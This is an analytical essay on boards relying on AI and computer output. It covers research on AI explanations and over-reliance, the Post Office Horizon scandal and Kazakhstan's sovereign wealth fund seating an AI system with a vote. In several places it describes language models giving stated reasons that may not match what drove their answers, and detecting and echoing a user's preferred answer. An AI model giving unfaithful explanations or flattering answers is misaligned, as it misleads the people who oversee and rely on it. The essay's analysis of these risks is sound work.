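People do badly on similar tests. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had influenced them. The finance director may be equally wrong about why she opposes the Penrose deal.

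But she can't forget what the chief executive wants and start again, whereas a language model starts each new chat without that information. Calder's company secretary could run the prompt in ten new chats with the sentence about the chief executive and ten without it. If the model recommends buying nine times with the sentence and five times without it, the sentence probably matters, since chance would produce a gap that large in that direction only about 7% of the time. This test takes an hour and is essentially the method the researchers used.

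Companies that must explain decisions to customers face the same problem. A lender that gives a rejected applicant a language model's stated reasons could breach the GDPR, because the Court of Justice requires the lender to explain the procedure and principles actually applied, and the stated reasons may not match them.

### Whether explanations reduce over-reliance

Even an accurate explanation can make people trust a system too much. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), people judged the tone of reviews and answered law school admission test questions with an AI's help. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong, but did not make the combined decisions more accurate than showing how confident the AI was.

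Seeing how a model works can also distract people from its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Those who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its estimates but worse at correcting it when it made a large mistake on an unusual flat, apparently because they had too much information to attend to.

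Explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2023) gave 731 people mazes to solve with an AI's help. Over-reliance fell when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's route much quicker to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan, Liao and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong. But people relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

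These were short tasks with definite answers, and the participants were not directors. Still, the results suggest that a board should ask for page references before fuller reasoning. If the board doubts a claim in the AI paper that the supermarket is likely to renew, another paragraph of argument will mostly make the claim more persuasive, whereas a reference to the renewal clause lets a director check it in two minutes.

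### Interpretable models or tested ones

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin wants high-stakes decisions to rely on models that people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model can never match it completely, because an explanation that did would be the model itself. If the explanation is wrong in one case in ten, users can't tell which cases those are. She also disputes that companies must give up accuracy to get a readable model. Her main example is COMPAS, commercial software that American courts use to predict reoffending. Her team found that a few rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences predicted arrests about as accurately as COMPAS did.

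Readable models can reveal errors that ordinary testing misses. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou, Gehrke and colleagues, 2015) describes models for predicting deaths from pneumonia that had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Patients with asthma had survived more often because hospitals gave them intensive care. Tests on past patients would have confirmed the pattern, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home could have killed people. A model of acquisitions could confuse cause and effect in the same way.

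By contrast, the philosopher Alex John London thinks good evidence that an AI system works matters more than an explanation of how it works. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he compares AI with medicines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood, but doctors had good evidence that both drugs worked. A convincing explanation can also be wrong. In the 1980s doctors gave some heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to save lives, until a large trial found that the drugs increased deaths.

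London's argument works best where a company can run something like a trial. A bank that makes thousands of small loans can compare a model's predictions with what borrowers repay, although it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A board approves too few acquisitions to test its forecasts this way.

Rudin's argument applies much better to Calder's forecasting model than to the model that processes 2,000 pages of documents. The forecasting model uses a modest number of measured variables from several hundred deals. With so little data, a short formula will often predict about as well as an opaque one, so the directors have good reason to insist on a formula they can read. The document model has no readable substitute, and nobody has tested it on enough comparable purchases to justify relying on it without understanding how it works, as doctors did with aspirin. The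 board can only treat the model's paper as a set of claims and have someone check the important ones against Penrose's documents.

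## The Post Office trusts its computer records over its sub-postmasters

Calder's directors can have someone check an AI paper's claims against Penrose's documents, but the sub-postmasters who ran Britain's post offices had no way to test the figures that led to some of them being imprisoned. Those figures came from Horizon, which was conventional accounting software, not AI. But the case is probably the best-documented example of a board weighing computer output against human reports, because a public inquiry has spent years collecting evidence. By July 2025 the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) had sat for 226 days, heard 298 witnesses and shared nearly 2.3 million pages with the parties.

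The Inquiry has published only the first of six volumes of its report, which came out in July 2025 and covers the human impact and compensation. A year later, the Inquiry's chair wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026) that the other five would appear together and were "some months away", partly because he must first let the people he criticises respond. They had not appeared by the end of November 2026, when Rowe reported on the parallel criminal investigation in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*. The Inquiry has therefore not yet ruled on the documents and testimony that make up the evidence about the board.

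### How Horizon produced a shortfall

Most sub-postmasters are self-employed and run a branch under contract. Horizon, the computer system Fujitsu supplied from 1999, recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash the branch should hold. If the sub-postmaster counted less, Horizon showed a shortfall, and the Post Office generally treated it as her debt. To start the next accounting period, she had to pay the money, agree to owe it, or declare cash she did not have. Many who could not pay falsely declared the cash, which is itself a crime.

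Some shortfalls were real, but software faults created others. In 2015 a branch in Ayrshire received an £8,000 cash delivery. The confirmation screen failed to close, the user kept pressing Enter, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

More than 500 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled in the High Court that the first version of Horizon, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust". He called the Post Office's denials "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat". He found that faults had caused false shortfalls many times, and that Fujitsu's staff could alter a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge.

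### The prosecutions and the redress

The Post Office investigated sub-postmasters and prosecuted many of them itself, although it was also the supposed victim. Rowe reports more than 700 convictions of branch managers between 1999 and 2015, which is roughly the number the Post Office obtained on its own. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that about 1,000 people were prosecuted, including those in cases brought by other prosecutors. Courts convicted all but 50 or 60 of them, and about 236 went to prison.

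At least 59 people told the Inquiry that they had considered suicide. Williams saw a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide* presents that possibility as fact in its headline, but the article describes some of the deaths in detail. Martin Griffiths killed himself in 2013 after the Post Office falsely accused him of stealing £100,000. The Inquiry heard that the Post Office paid his widow compensation in stages and had her sign a non-disclosure agreement.

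The sub-postmasters who sued settled for about £58 million in 2019, but legal and funding costs took most of it, leaving them roughly £20,000 each. Later schemes have paid far more, and Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, its response to Volume 1 of the inquiry report, puts the total at over £1.2 billion for 9,100 people. Williams also recommended that officials explain what "full and fair" redress means. His answer, which the Department for Business and Trade's *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025) reproduces, was that claimants should get what a civil court would award them. Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, still describes the process as slow and adversarial, and blames the Post Office's approach as well as its lawyers.

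### The presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a Ministry of Justice call for evidence, describes this rule and the stricter one it replaced. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed a third version in the House of Lords.

| Rule | Who had to show what |
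|---|---|
| Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, until 2000 | Whoever relied on a computer document had to show that the computer was working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document |
| The presumption, since 2000 | The other side must show that the software may have been faulty, and only then must whoever relies on it prove that it worked |
| Chakrabarti's amendment | If the other side reasonably challenged the evidence, the court would have to be satisfied that it was reliable |

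The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended the change in 1997 because it thought section 69 served "no useful purpose", according to Barrister Magazine's *Evidence from computers*. It assumed that an old presumption about "mechanical instruments" would cover computers. The comparison is poor because software can handle millions of transactions correctly and then fail on one rare combination of events. Stephen Mason, a barrister who has long written about electronic evidence, calls the presumption factually incorrect in Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable*.

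To rebut the presumption, the accused needs only some evidence of a possible fault, but the evidence about Horizon's faults was in Fujitsu's error logs. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* makes the general point that such evidence is rarely available without access to the system. The prosecution still had to prove theft or false accounting beyond reasonable doubt, but in practice it could produce a Horizon record and ask the sub-postmaster where the money had gone, which an innocent person could not answer.

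The old rule, section 69, might not have saved her, because in 1993 the House of Lords held that a witness who knew how a computer operated could satisfy it without being an expert. The court accepted a store detective's evidence about the tills, so the Post Office could have called someone from Fujitsu to vouch for Horizon. The Post Office's failure to disclose the known bugs probably did at least as much harm as the presumption.

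Parliament has not abolished the presumption. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters as an MP, understood that the minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules. He pointed out that France, Germany and India demand more proof of a system's reliability, and that their criminal courts still function. Baroness Kidron asked how accused people would challenge a system they could not access. New disclosure rules could help them do so even if the presumption stays.

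### What reached the directors

Sub-postmasters complained to helplines and managers for years. *Computer Weekly* published seven of their stories in May 2009. In August 2010 Rod Ismay, a senior finance manager, wrote an internal defence of Horizon. He advised against an independent review and warned that the Post Office would have to disclose it in court, which could halt current prosecutions and raise questions about past ones. He later told the Inquiry that his boss had asked only for reasons to be confident in Horizon.

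Alice Perkins became chair in 2011. That September she met a partner at Ernst & Young, the Post Office's auditor. In her notes of the meeting, she described Horizon as a "real risk" for the auditors, recorded a question about whether it captured data accurately, and wrote that suspects in fraud cases were blaming the system. She told the Inquiry that she had not taken this as a warning that Horizon was unreliable.

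In January 2012 a non-executive director, Les Owen, asked for assurance that the sub-postmasters' claims were unfounded. According to the minutes, the general counsel, Susan Crichton, replied that an internal audit of Horizon had been very positive and that the business had won every criminal prosecution in which it relied on the system. Even if that was true, the convictions were weak evidence that Horizon worked, because the courts had presumed that it did.

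Under pressure from MPs, the Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight in 2012. In their interim report of July 2013, the accountants said they had so far found no system-wide problem, but they described two bugs that had affected 76 branches and criticised the Post Office's unhelpful response to people who reported problems. The Post Office emphasised the lack of a system-wide problem in its public statement.

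On 15 July, a week after the report, a barrister named Simon Clarke advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence had known about bugs and not told the courts. Clarke thought this put the Post Office in breach of its duties as a prosecutor. The board met the next day. The chief executive, Paula Vennells, presented the paper on Second Sight instead of Crichton, who waited outside. According to the minutes, the directors were concerned that the review exposed the business to claims of wrongful prosecution. The directors also learned that outside lawyers were reviewing old cases. Perkins and Vennells both said they did not see Clarke's advice at the time.

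After fourteen years of prosecutions, the Post Office still had no objective report on Horizon's reliability, as the law firm Linklaters pointed out in March 2014. The board responded by commissioning Deloitte, which studied documents but did not test the system. Deloitte did find a procedure that let Fujitsu add transactions to a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's approval.

Before a parliamentary hearing in early 2015, Vennells emailed colleagues to ask whether anyone could access the system remotely. She asked for the true answer, but also wrote, "I need to say no it is not possible". A subordinate who reads that knows which answer she wants, much as a chatbot can detect a user's preference from the prompt. The Post Office kept denying publicly that anyone could alter branch accounts remotely. That year it dismissed Second Sight and closed the scheme for mediating sub-postmasters'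 complaints.

Tim Parker, who replaced Perkins, commissioned another review from the barrister Jonathan Swift. In February 2016 Swift recommended more work, including on remote access. Parker did not give the report to the other directors. He told the Inquiry that the new general counsel, Jane MacLeod, had advised him to restrict it to protect legal privilege, and that he now thought this was a mistake. The Post Office later spent more than £100 million fighting the sub-postmasters in court, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. In March 2019, after losing the first trial, the board approved an attempt to remove the judge, Fraser, for apparent bias. Two eminent lawyers supported the attempt, but the question of bias had little to do with whether Horizon worked.

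### Whether the directors were misled

Former directors told the Inquiry that managers and lawyers had failed to give them vital information. Vennells, who was both a director and the most senior manager, said she had been "too trusting" and had not sensed a conspiracy, according to The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*. Clarke's advice and Swift's report support part of the directors' account. But MacLeod refused to give oral evidence, so nobody has cross-examined her on what she told the board and why.

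Even if managers and lawyers withheld what the directors say they did, the directors had several warnings. By the summer of 2014 they had Second Sight's finding about 76 branches and knew that no objective report on Horizon existed. The chair also had the auditor's warning. Their position is therefore weaker than that of Star's non-executives, who mostly lacked the crucial facts. British law also gives directors no automatic protection for relying on others.

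Owen asked the right question in January 2012, but the board accepted the prosecuting organisation's answer about an audit that directors had not yet read. An independent test of Horizon at that point would have come too late for most of the people convicted, but it could have spared others and shortened the wait for redress.

### Why the complaints never added up

Each complaint reached the Post Office as one person's dispute with a system that seemed to work everywhere else. The helpline often told sub-postmasters that nobody else had the problem. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called the helpline 91 times. The Post Office sued him over a shortfall of about £25,000, and in 2007 he lost and had to pay £321,000 in costs, which bankrupted him.

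Automation bias may explain part of this, but a careful manager could have made the same mistake by judging each case separately. Suppose he is 99% sure that Horizon does not create false shortfalls, and a sub-postmaster swears that she took nothing. Guilty people also deny theft, so her complaint is perhaps only twice as likely if Horizon is faulty as if it is sound. It should raise his estimate of a fault from 1% to about 2%, and he sides with the computer. If ten managers each handle one complaint, each reaches about 2%. Someone who saw all ten complaints together should reach about 91%, because the odds start at 1 to 99 and double with each complaint.

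That calculation assumes the complaints are independent. This was reasonable before the 2009 article, when most of the complainants had never heard of one another. Afterwards, a guilty person could have copied the excuse from the press, and in 2010 a Post Office lawyer wrote of defendants joining a "Horizon bashing" bandwagon. Publicity weakened the later complaints as evidence, but not those people had made years earlier.

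After the Ayrshire branch reported its £24,000 shortfall, Fujitsu searched for similar duplicates and quickly found a pattern. There were 112 of them, which had occurred at 88 branches over five years. Staff had corrected most of them one at a time.

A rare error can account for most accusations, although the Post Office's expert argued before Fraser that bugs were too rare to explain the sub-postmasters' losses. Suppose that 12,000 branches balance their accounts every month, and that one balance in a thousand shows a false shortfall. That produces 144 false shortfalls a year. If 50 real thefts also come to light each year, only about a quarter of the shortfalls are thefts, even though Horizon is right 99.9% of the time. (The rates are invented, and the calculation leaves out honest counting mistakes.) The directors could have asked how many shortfalls remained unexplained each year and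 how many people blamed Horizon, without having to decide whether any one sub-postmaster was honest.

Nigel Railton, the current chair, admitted in a Post Office statement (2025) that the organisation "did not listen to postmasters". Many employees answered postmasters' calls, but nobody collected what they heard and took it to the board.

### What the board owed the people it accused

Pooled records can show that a system is unreliable without showing that any particular person is innocent. When Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions by a single Act in 2024, it accepted that it would probably clear a few guilty people, because it judged this fairer than making every innocent person wait for a court to hear their case.

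A system can be reliable enough for one purpose and not for another. An accountant could sensibly enter a £2,000 shortfall in the monthly figures from Horizon alone and correct it later. Taking someone's savings over the same shortfall requires better evidence, and imprisoning her requires much better evidence. The Post Office relied on much the same records for all three purposes.

Fairness also required someone outside the dispute to check the evidence, because the Post Office collected the money, investigated the suspects and decided whom to prosecute. British directors must consider their company's business relationships and reputation, so the treatment of sub-postmasters was their concern. They had a financial reason to care too, because the redress has cost far more than the shortfalls were worth.

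The Post Office still seems to trust its computer records over its sub-postmasters. Some sub-postmasters used an earlier program called Capture, which ran from floppy disks. In March 2026, according to Parallel Parliament, Lord Beamish complained that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal after initially telling him it had no information about the program. The woman whose conviction was being appealed had died, and her elderly husband was still waiting for the result.

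### From Horizon to AI advice

The Post Office depended on Fujitsu for both the records and expert evidence about them, and Fujitsu had a commercial interest in keeping its contract. A board that asks an AI supplier whether its model is reliable is in a similar position. Before signing the contract, the board should secure the right to have someone else test the system.

Admitting an error also gets harder with every decision based on the system. In 2010 Ismay saw that a review might reopen old convictions, and he treated this as a reason not to hold one, when it was a strong reason to do so. If Calder closes Penrose's depot because of an AI forecast and the forecast then looks wrong, Calder's directors will have 300 dismissals to explain. They would find it easier to agree before the closure on a date for an independent check than to ask for a check afterwards.

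The people best placed to notice a mistake may also be easy to ignore. Depot drivers might write that the AI paper's delivery times are wrong. A manager could reasonably discount each letter, since the driver who wrote it wants to keep his job. But if eleven drivers separately name the same road, the board should hear about it, and someone should time the journey.

Horizon is an imperfect comparison for an AI adviser because its faults could, in principle, be traced. Engineers could find the faulty code and use the logs to see which branches it had affected. A language model's false statement usually can't be traced to a single line of code, so a board has to rely more on repeated tests and on reports from people who know the facts.

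The presumption that computers operate correctly fits AI even less well than it fitted Horizon. The Ministry of Justice wants any reform to cover AI output, and Probable Futures, a research project at Northumbria University, argues that the law has not kept up with probabilistic systems. If a model gives a deal a 70% chance of success and the deal fails, the model may still have worked as its designers intended. Even with proof that the computer was operating correctly, a court would know very little about whether anyone should have relied on it.

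Horizon showed a £24,000 shortfall but made no recommendations, and people decided that someone had stolen the money. Investigators, lawyers and managers could each have questioned that conclusion, but few did. An AI system can produce the figure, infer theft and recommend dismissal in one paragraph, which leaves fewer points at which a person has to think about the case. It could also read ten years of helpline logs in an afternoon and group complaints about the same fault, if a director thought to ask.

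## Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund gives an AI system a board seat

An AI system's recommendation normally has no effect until directors vote for it. In September 2025, Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, gave an AI system called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) a vote on its board. The fund owns many of the country's largest companies, in oil and gas, mining, railways and telecoms, and has $96 billion in assets, according to *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026). The government is its only shareholder, and Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov chairs its board.

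### What the fund appointed

The government removed a director from Samruk-Kazyna's board on 25 September 2025, leaving six, according to the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange's *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025). SKAI, the AI system, joined the next day. The fund's announcement, *First in the Region* (2025), describes a system that analyses internal and external rules and the board's decisions since 2008. It is based on Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model, and runs in a closed system on a supercomputer at Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies.

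*Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025), the government's account of the first meeting, adds that the fund uploaded all the board's documents from 2008 onwards and trained SKAI "accordingly". That could mean developers adjusted the model's parameters, or only that the model can search the documents when it writes an answer. A director can ask which documents a search found, but if developers adjusted the parameters, nobody can trace how the old decisions influence SKAI's votes. Those decisions may also be poor examples to learn from. In December 2026 President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev complained of ineffective boards at the fund and said people had come to associate it with bureaucracy, inefficiency and corruption.

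At that first meeting, in October 2025, SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from Kazakh producers had risen by 75% in a year, from 411 billion to 721 billion tenge. The percentage is correct. The number of producers fell from 516 to 497 over the same period, so more money went to slightly fewer firms. The government's account also gives only 414 contracts for the earlier year, which seems too few for 516 producers, so the figure is probably missing a digit. The mistake may be the press office's rather than SKAI's.

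The account doesn't mention SKAI commenting on how much the fund had bought without competition. Tokayev raised that subject a year later. He said that 57% of the fund's non-competitive purchases were deals between its own companies, and that the fund wrote the purchasing rules, did the buying and checked its own compliance.

### How SKAI has voted

*SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (BAQ.KZ, 2026) reports what seems to be the only public account of SKAI's votes, a remark by the fund's managing director for digitalisation at a government briefing in January 2026. He said SKAI had taken part in six board meetings, each with three to seven items. It writes a conclusion on every item and votes on that basis. Like the other members, it had voted in favour of practically every item.

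That makes between 18 and 42 votes. "Practically all" could include an abstention or a vote against, but he did not describe one or give reasons for any vote. SKAI may have agreed because the proposals were good, because management wrote the papers to support them, or because they resembled proposals that the board had been approving since 2008. Outsiders would need the written conclusions to know which reasons applied.

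SKAI's vote has probably not changed any board decision so far. The board had six human directors in autumn 2025, and with that number SKAI's vote would change the result only if they split three to three. If each director independently supported 95% of proposals (an invented figure), a tie would happen about once in 470 votes. The board considered 79 matters in 2025, and at that rate a tie would happen about once every six years.

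### An independent member, or an additional one

The fund's announcement calls SKAI a "digital independent member" with voting rights. *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (Ospanov, 2025), an analysis by a lawyer at the Central Asian firm Unicase, reports that a notice to the stock exchange also described it as an independent director. In December 2025 the government elected another director, and KASE's *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors* (2025) put the board at "eight people", which is correct only if SKAI is counted.

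The governance section of Samruk-Kazyna's 2025 report, *Board of Directors*, also counts SKAI among the board's eight members, but the four independent directors it lists are all human. Only independent directors may sit on the audit committee, so this would exclude SKAI.

A third description comes from the fund's railway company, which drafted a prospectus in 2026 to sell shares in Hong Kong. Its chapter *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder* calls SKAI "an additional member on a pilot basis" and does not mention a vote. Lawyers word such documents cautiously because investors can sue over misleading statements. "Additional" might mean SKAI is not counted as a regular member, or just that the government added a seat.

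These accounts leave it unclear whether SKAI counts towards the quorum (the minimum number of members for a valid meeting), whether its vote can make up a majority, and what happens if it produces a tie. The question of ties matters more than it did in 2025. Four of the seven human directors are independent and could outvote the other three, who are the prime minister, a presidential assistant and the chief executive. If SKAI has a full vote, the independent directors hold only half of the votes.

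### The law in Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons, meaning human beings, to be directors. The fund replied to critics that it is governed by a separate law, under which its board consists of a chair and members elected by the sole shareholder. Ospanov points out that this rule covers who elects the directors, not who is eligible. The ordinary company law also applies to the fund unless the separate law makes an exception, and it makes none for the requirement that directors be human.

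The country's financial regulator took the same view in January 2026. TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* quotes its letter, which an association of minority shareholders had requested and published. The regulator wrote that the natural-person rule is mandatory for every joint-stock company, whoever owns it, and that an independent director needs professional judgment and personal responsibility. The letter is an opinion, not a court ruling, and SKAI kept its seat. The fund's 2025 report still lists SKAI, alongside a director who joined in April 2026.

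The association had already asked the Prosecutor General whether the appointment was legal. Its lawyers feared that courts could cancel every decision in which SKAI took part, according to Profit.kz's *К «Самрук-Казына» возникли вопросы из-за ИИ в составе правления*. The risk is probably smaller than they feared. Ospanov says a director can challenge a decision only if the board broke the required procedure and the director missed the meeting or voted against the decision. A shareholder can challenge an unlawful decision that harms the company's interests or the shareholder's own, but the fund's only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI.

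A court might also ignore SKAI's vote and see whether the decision still had a majority. A unanimous decision would still stand, but one passed four to three with SKAI in the majority would not. Postal votes are riskier because they count only if enough ballots arrive in time. Ospanov asks who would sign SKAI's ballot. Kazakh directors may not delegate their work, and a court might decide that employees who upload SKAI's papers and sign for it are doing delegated work.

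The board decides on large borrowings, share sales and stakes in other companies. Ospanov suggests that investors ask the fund to promise in writing to compensate them if a court cancels one of these decisions on procedural grounds.

### Australia, Delaware and the United Kingdom

SKAI could not be a director in Australia, where the Corporations Act allows only an individual aged 18 or over to hold the position. Delaware's corporation law likewise requires every director to be a natural person.

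British law is looser. A company needs at least one human director, but another company can hold a second seat. An AI system is neither a human nor a company, so it still can't be appointed directly. Somebody could try to get round this by making a company the director and letting software decide how it votes. If that company was British, it would need a human director too, and that person would have to answer for leaving its votes to the software.

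British law also upholds the acts of a person whose appointment as a director later turns out to be defective, which protects outsiders who relied on those acts. The rule covers only the acts of "a person", so it might not validate a decision that depended on an AI system's vote.

### Earlier appointments

Companies have announced AI board members since 2014. That May the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures said it had put Vital, an algorithm for assessing life-science companies, on its board. Hong Kong law did not recognise Vital as a director, and the firm's managing partner later said it had observer status, although Fergana, a news agency that covers Central Asia, repeats the claim that it could vote. The partners had reportedly agreed not to invest in any company that Vital did not support. If so, Vital could veto investments, which is more power than SKAI seems to have.

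Later appointments were more modest. In 2016 the Finnish company Tieto put a system called Alicia T. on the leadership team of its data business rather than on its main board. In 2024 International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi investment group, created the post of AI observer for Aiden Insight, which follows the board's discussions and offers analysis but cannot vote. That year the American robot maker Realbotix appointed one of its humanoid robots as an adviser to its board.

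All these announcements were also good publicity, particularly for companies that sell AI or robots. IT specialists who spoke to Fergana called SKAI a publicity stunt, though one thought it could be useful with well-organised data. The fund could want both publicity and useful advice. The AI board in the Wharton and INSEAD experiment performed well in discussion, and a system that did the same for the fund would help its directors whether or not it could vote.

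### Questioned, sued, disqualified and shamed

An AI board member can bear very few of the consequences that a human director may face for a bad decision. The human may have to explain herself in court, pay damages, accept a ban from running companies, and face people who know what she did.

SKAI can answer questions about its vote, but its answers may not describe what produced it. If the fund keeps the exact version of the model, its instructions and the documents it was given, an investigator can check those answers by rerunning the vote with one fact changed. Without those records, the explanation would come from a later version of SKAI that did not cast the vote.

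Suing SKAI would be pointless, since it owns nothing and the law does not treat it as a person. Someone could sue the fund instead, but if the bad decision harmed the fund itself, it would be paying itself. Human directors often don't pay either, because companies insure them, but the insurance may not cover dishonesty or penalties like the one against Star's former chief executive.

The government can remove SKAI from the board as easily as it can remove a person, and that would protect the fund. Disqualifying a person also keeps her off other boards and takes away part of her income, which gives other directors a reason to be careful. If SKAI were banned, another company could still use the same language model under a different name. SKAI also has no career or reputation to lose, so shame would not deter it.

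Interfax's *В Казахстане скоро назначат нового главу госфонда "Самрук-Казына"* reports that Kazakhstan's security service detained Nurlan Zhakupov, the fund's chief executive, in November 2026 on suspicion of corruption. The accusation is unproven, and the report does not connect SKAI with it. Bektenov responded by promising stronger boards and audit committees, and more personal responsibility for managers. The government appointed a new chief executive on 1 December. An AI member can help an audit committee search for suspicious payments, but it cannot take personal responsibility for missing them.

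### Who controls an AI member when the government owns the company

Independent directors are supposed to have no ties to the managers they supervise or to a controlling shareholder, but SKAI depends on both. The fund develops it as part of a group-wide AI system, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Actively Introduces AI Solutions into Production Processes*, so the managers are in charge of building one of their own supervisors. The ministry for artificial intelligence, which is part of the prime minister's government, owns the underlying model.

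The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana that people will write SKAI's prompts, and that the public will never learn the wording because it is "a kind of corporate quasi–state secret". Even a short prompt can strongly affect SKAI's decisions. An instruction to "support national development priorities" would favour a railway that loses money, while one to "protect the long-term value of the fund" might count against it.

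The government can also put pressure on human directors, since it can dismiss them before their terms end. But a director under pressure can refuse, have her refusal recorded in the minutes, or resign, and outsiders may notice. If someone changes SKAI's instructions just before a vote, or updates the model in a way that makes it more likely to approve large projects, nobody outside will know unless the fund keeps a log and lets an auditor read it.

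The fund's conflict-of-interest rules show how poorly the role of director fits SKAI. Board members must declare their conflicts and may not vote on matters where they have one. An employee of Kazakhtelecom would presumably have to abstain from a vote on money for Kazakhtelecom. SKAI runs on Kazakhtelecom's computers. It gains nothing from that, but the people who maintain those computers might, so they should declare the conflict.

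A state is entitled to influence a fund it owns, and the prime minister and the presidential assistant already represent it on the board. If the government or managers it appoints give SKAI its instructions, SKAI is closer to a third government representative than to an independent director.

### A vote of four to three

Suppose the law let Calder, the haulage company, add an AI system to its six human directors. The humans split three to three over buying Penrose, and the AI system casts the deciding vote to buy. A year later the supermarket takes its business elsewhere. Calder loses £50 million and 300 people lose their jobs.

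The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the problem in a 2004 article on machines that learn. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they know how it behaves and can control it. A learning machine changes its behaviour with experience, so they may be unable to predict or prevent what it does, and Matthias thought it unfair to blame them in that case. The machine can't take the blame either, which leaves a responsibility gap.

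Calder seems to have one. The supplier never heard of Penrose. Three directors opposed the purchase, and the three who supported it can argue that they would have lost without the AI system.

But their argument is wrong, because all four votes in favour were necessary. Any of the three directors who voted for the purchase could have stopped it by voting against it, just as the AI system could. The AI system appears to have cast the deciding vote only because we counted the human votes first. The three directors are therefore as answerable as they would be after any other four-to-three vote, and a court could ask whether they read the papers and had reasons of their own.

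Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2015 that complicated machines do not inevitably create a responsibility gap, because people choose the arrangements for holding one another to account. On that view, whoever gave the AI system its seat must also answer for that choice, including whether they tested the system on past acquisitions and whether they knew that it ignored how much a target depended on one customer. The three directors who voted against the purchase may share this responsibility if they had agreed to the appointment.

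Matthias's argument is still partly right. Suppose the three human supporters were careful and had sound reasons, but the AI system voted to buy because it misread the supermarket's contract. A human director who carelessly made that mistake would have breached her duty of care. The AI system has no such duty, and the people who appointed it did nothing wrong if they tested it properly. Companies often lose money without anyone being at fault, but in this case a vote was careless and nobody is responsible for it. This gap in responsibility covers one of the seven votes. It would be wider if AI systems held three of the seven seats, because one human director could then join them to approve the purchase against the other three.

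Johnson's reply works less well for Samruk-Kazyna, because the government appointed SKAI and is also the only shareholder with a right to complain. Kazakhstan's citizens bear the losses, but they can't sue as shareholders, so they depend on politicians, prosecutors and journalists to hold anyone to account.

Calder could avoid most of the problem by using the same system as an adviser. The human directors would still be tied, and depending on the company's rules, the purchase would fail or the chair would have a casting vote. The system's analysis could change the result only by persuading a director, who would then have to defend her vote. Giving the system a seat makes a difference mainly when the human directors are evenly divided, which is when the company most needs someone who can explain the decision.

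### Blaming the nearest person

After a failure, people may also blame someone who had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator may take the blame for an automated system's failure, protecting the system and its makers. One of her examples is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot switched itself off when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They made serious mistakes, but much of the time, people who blamed them overlooked how automation had shaped their training and the situation they faced.

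At Calder, the person closest to the failure might be the company secretary, who uploads the papers and signs the ballot for the AI system. If the finance director sent a late note about the supermarket and she did not upload it, she would be easy to blame, because everyone can understand a missing document. But she did not choose the system, write its instructions or decide that it should vote, and perhaps nobody told her that it would receive only what she uploaded. Blaming her would be fair if she had withheld the note on purpose. Otherwise, the investigation should start with the people who let a £90 million decision depend on one upload.

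The employees who upload documents for SKAI and configure its part in meetings could be in the same position. A board can protect them by making one senior director responsible for an AI member's data, instructions and updates, and letting that director withhold the AI's vote if something looks wrong. But that director would then almost have two votes, which is a good reason not to give the AI system a vote.
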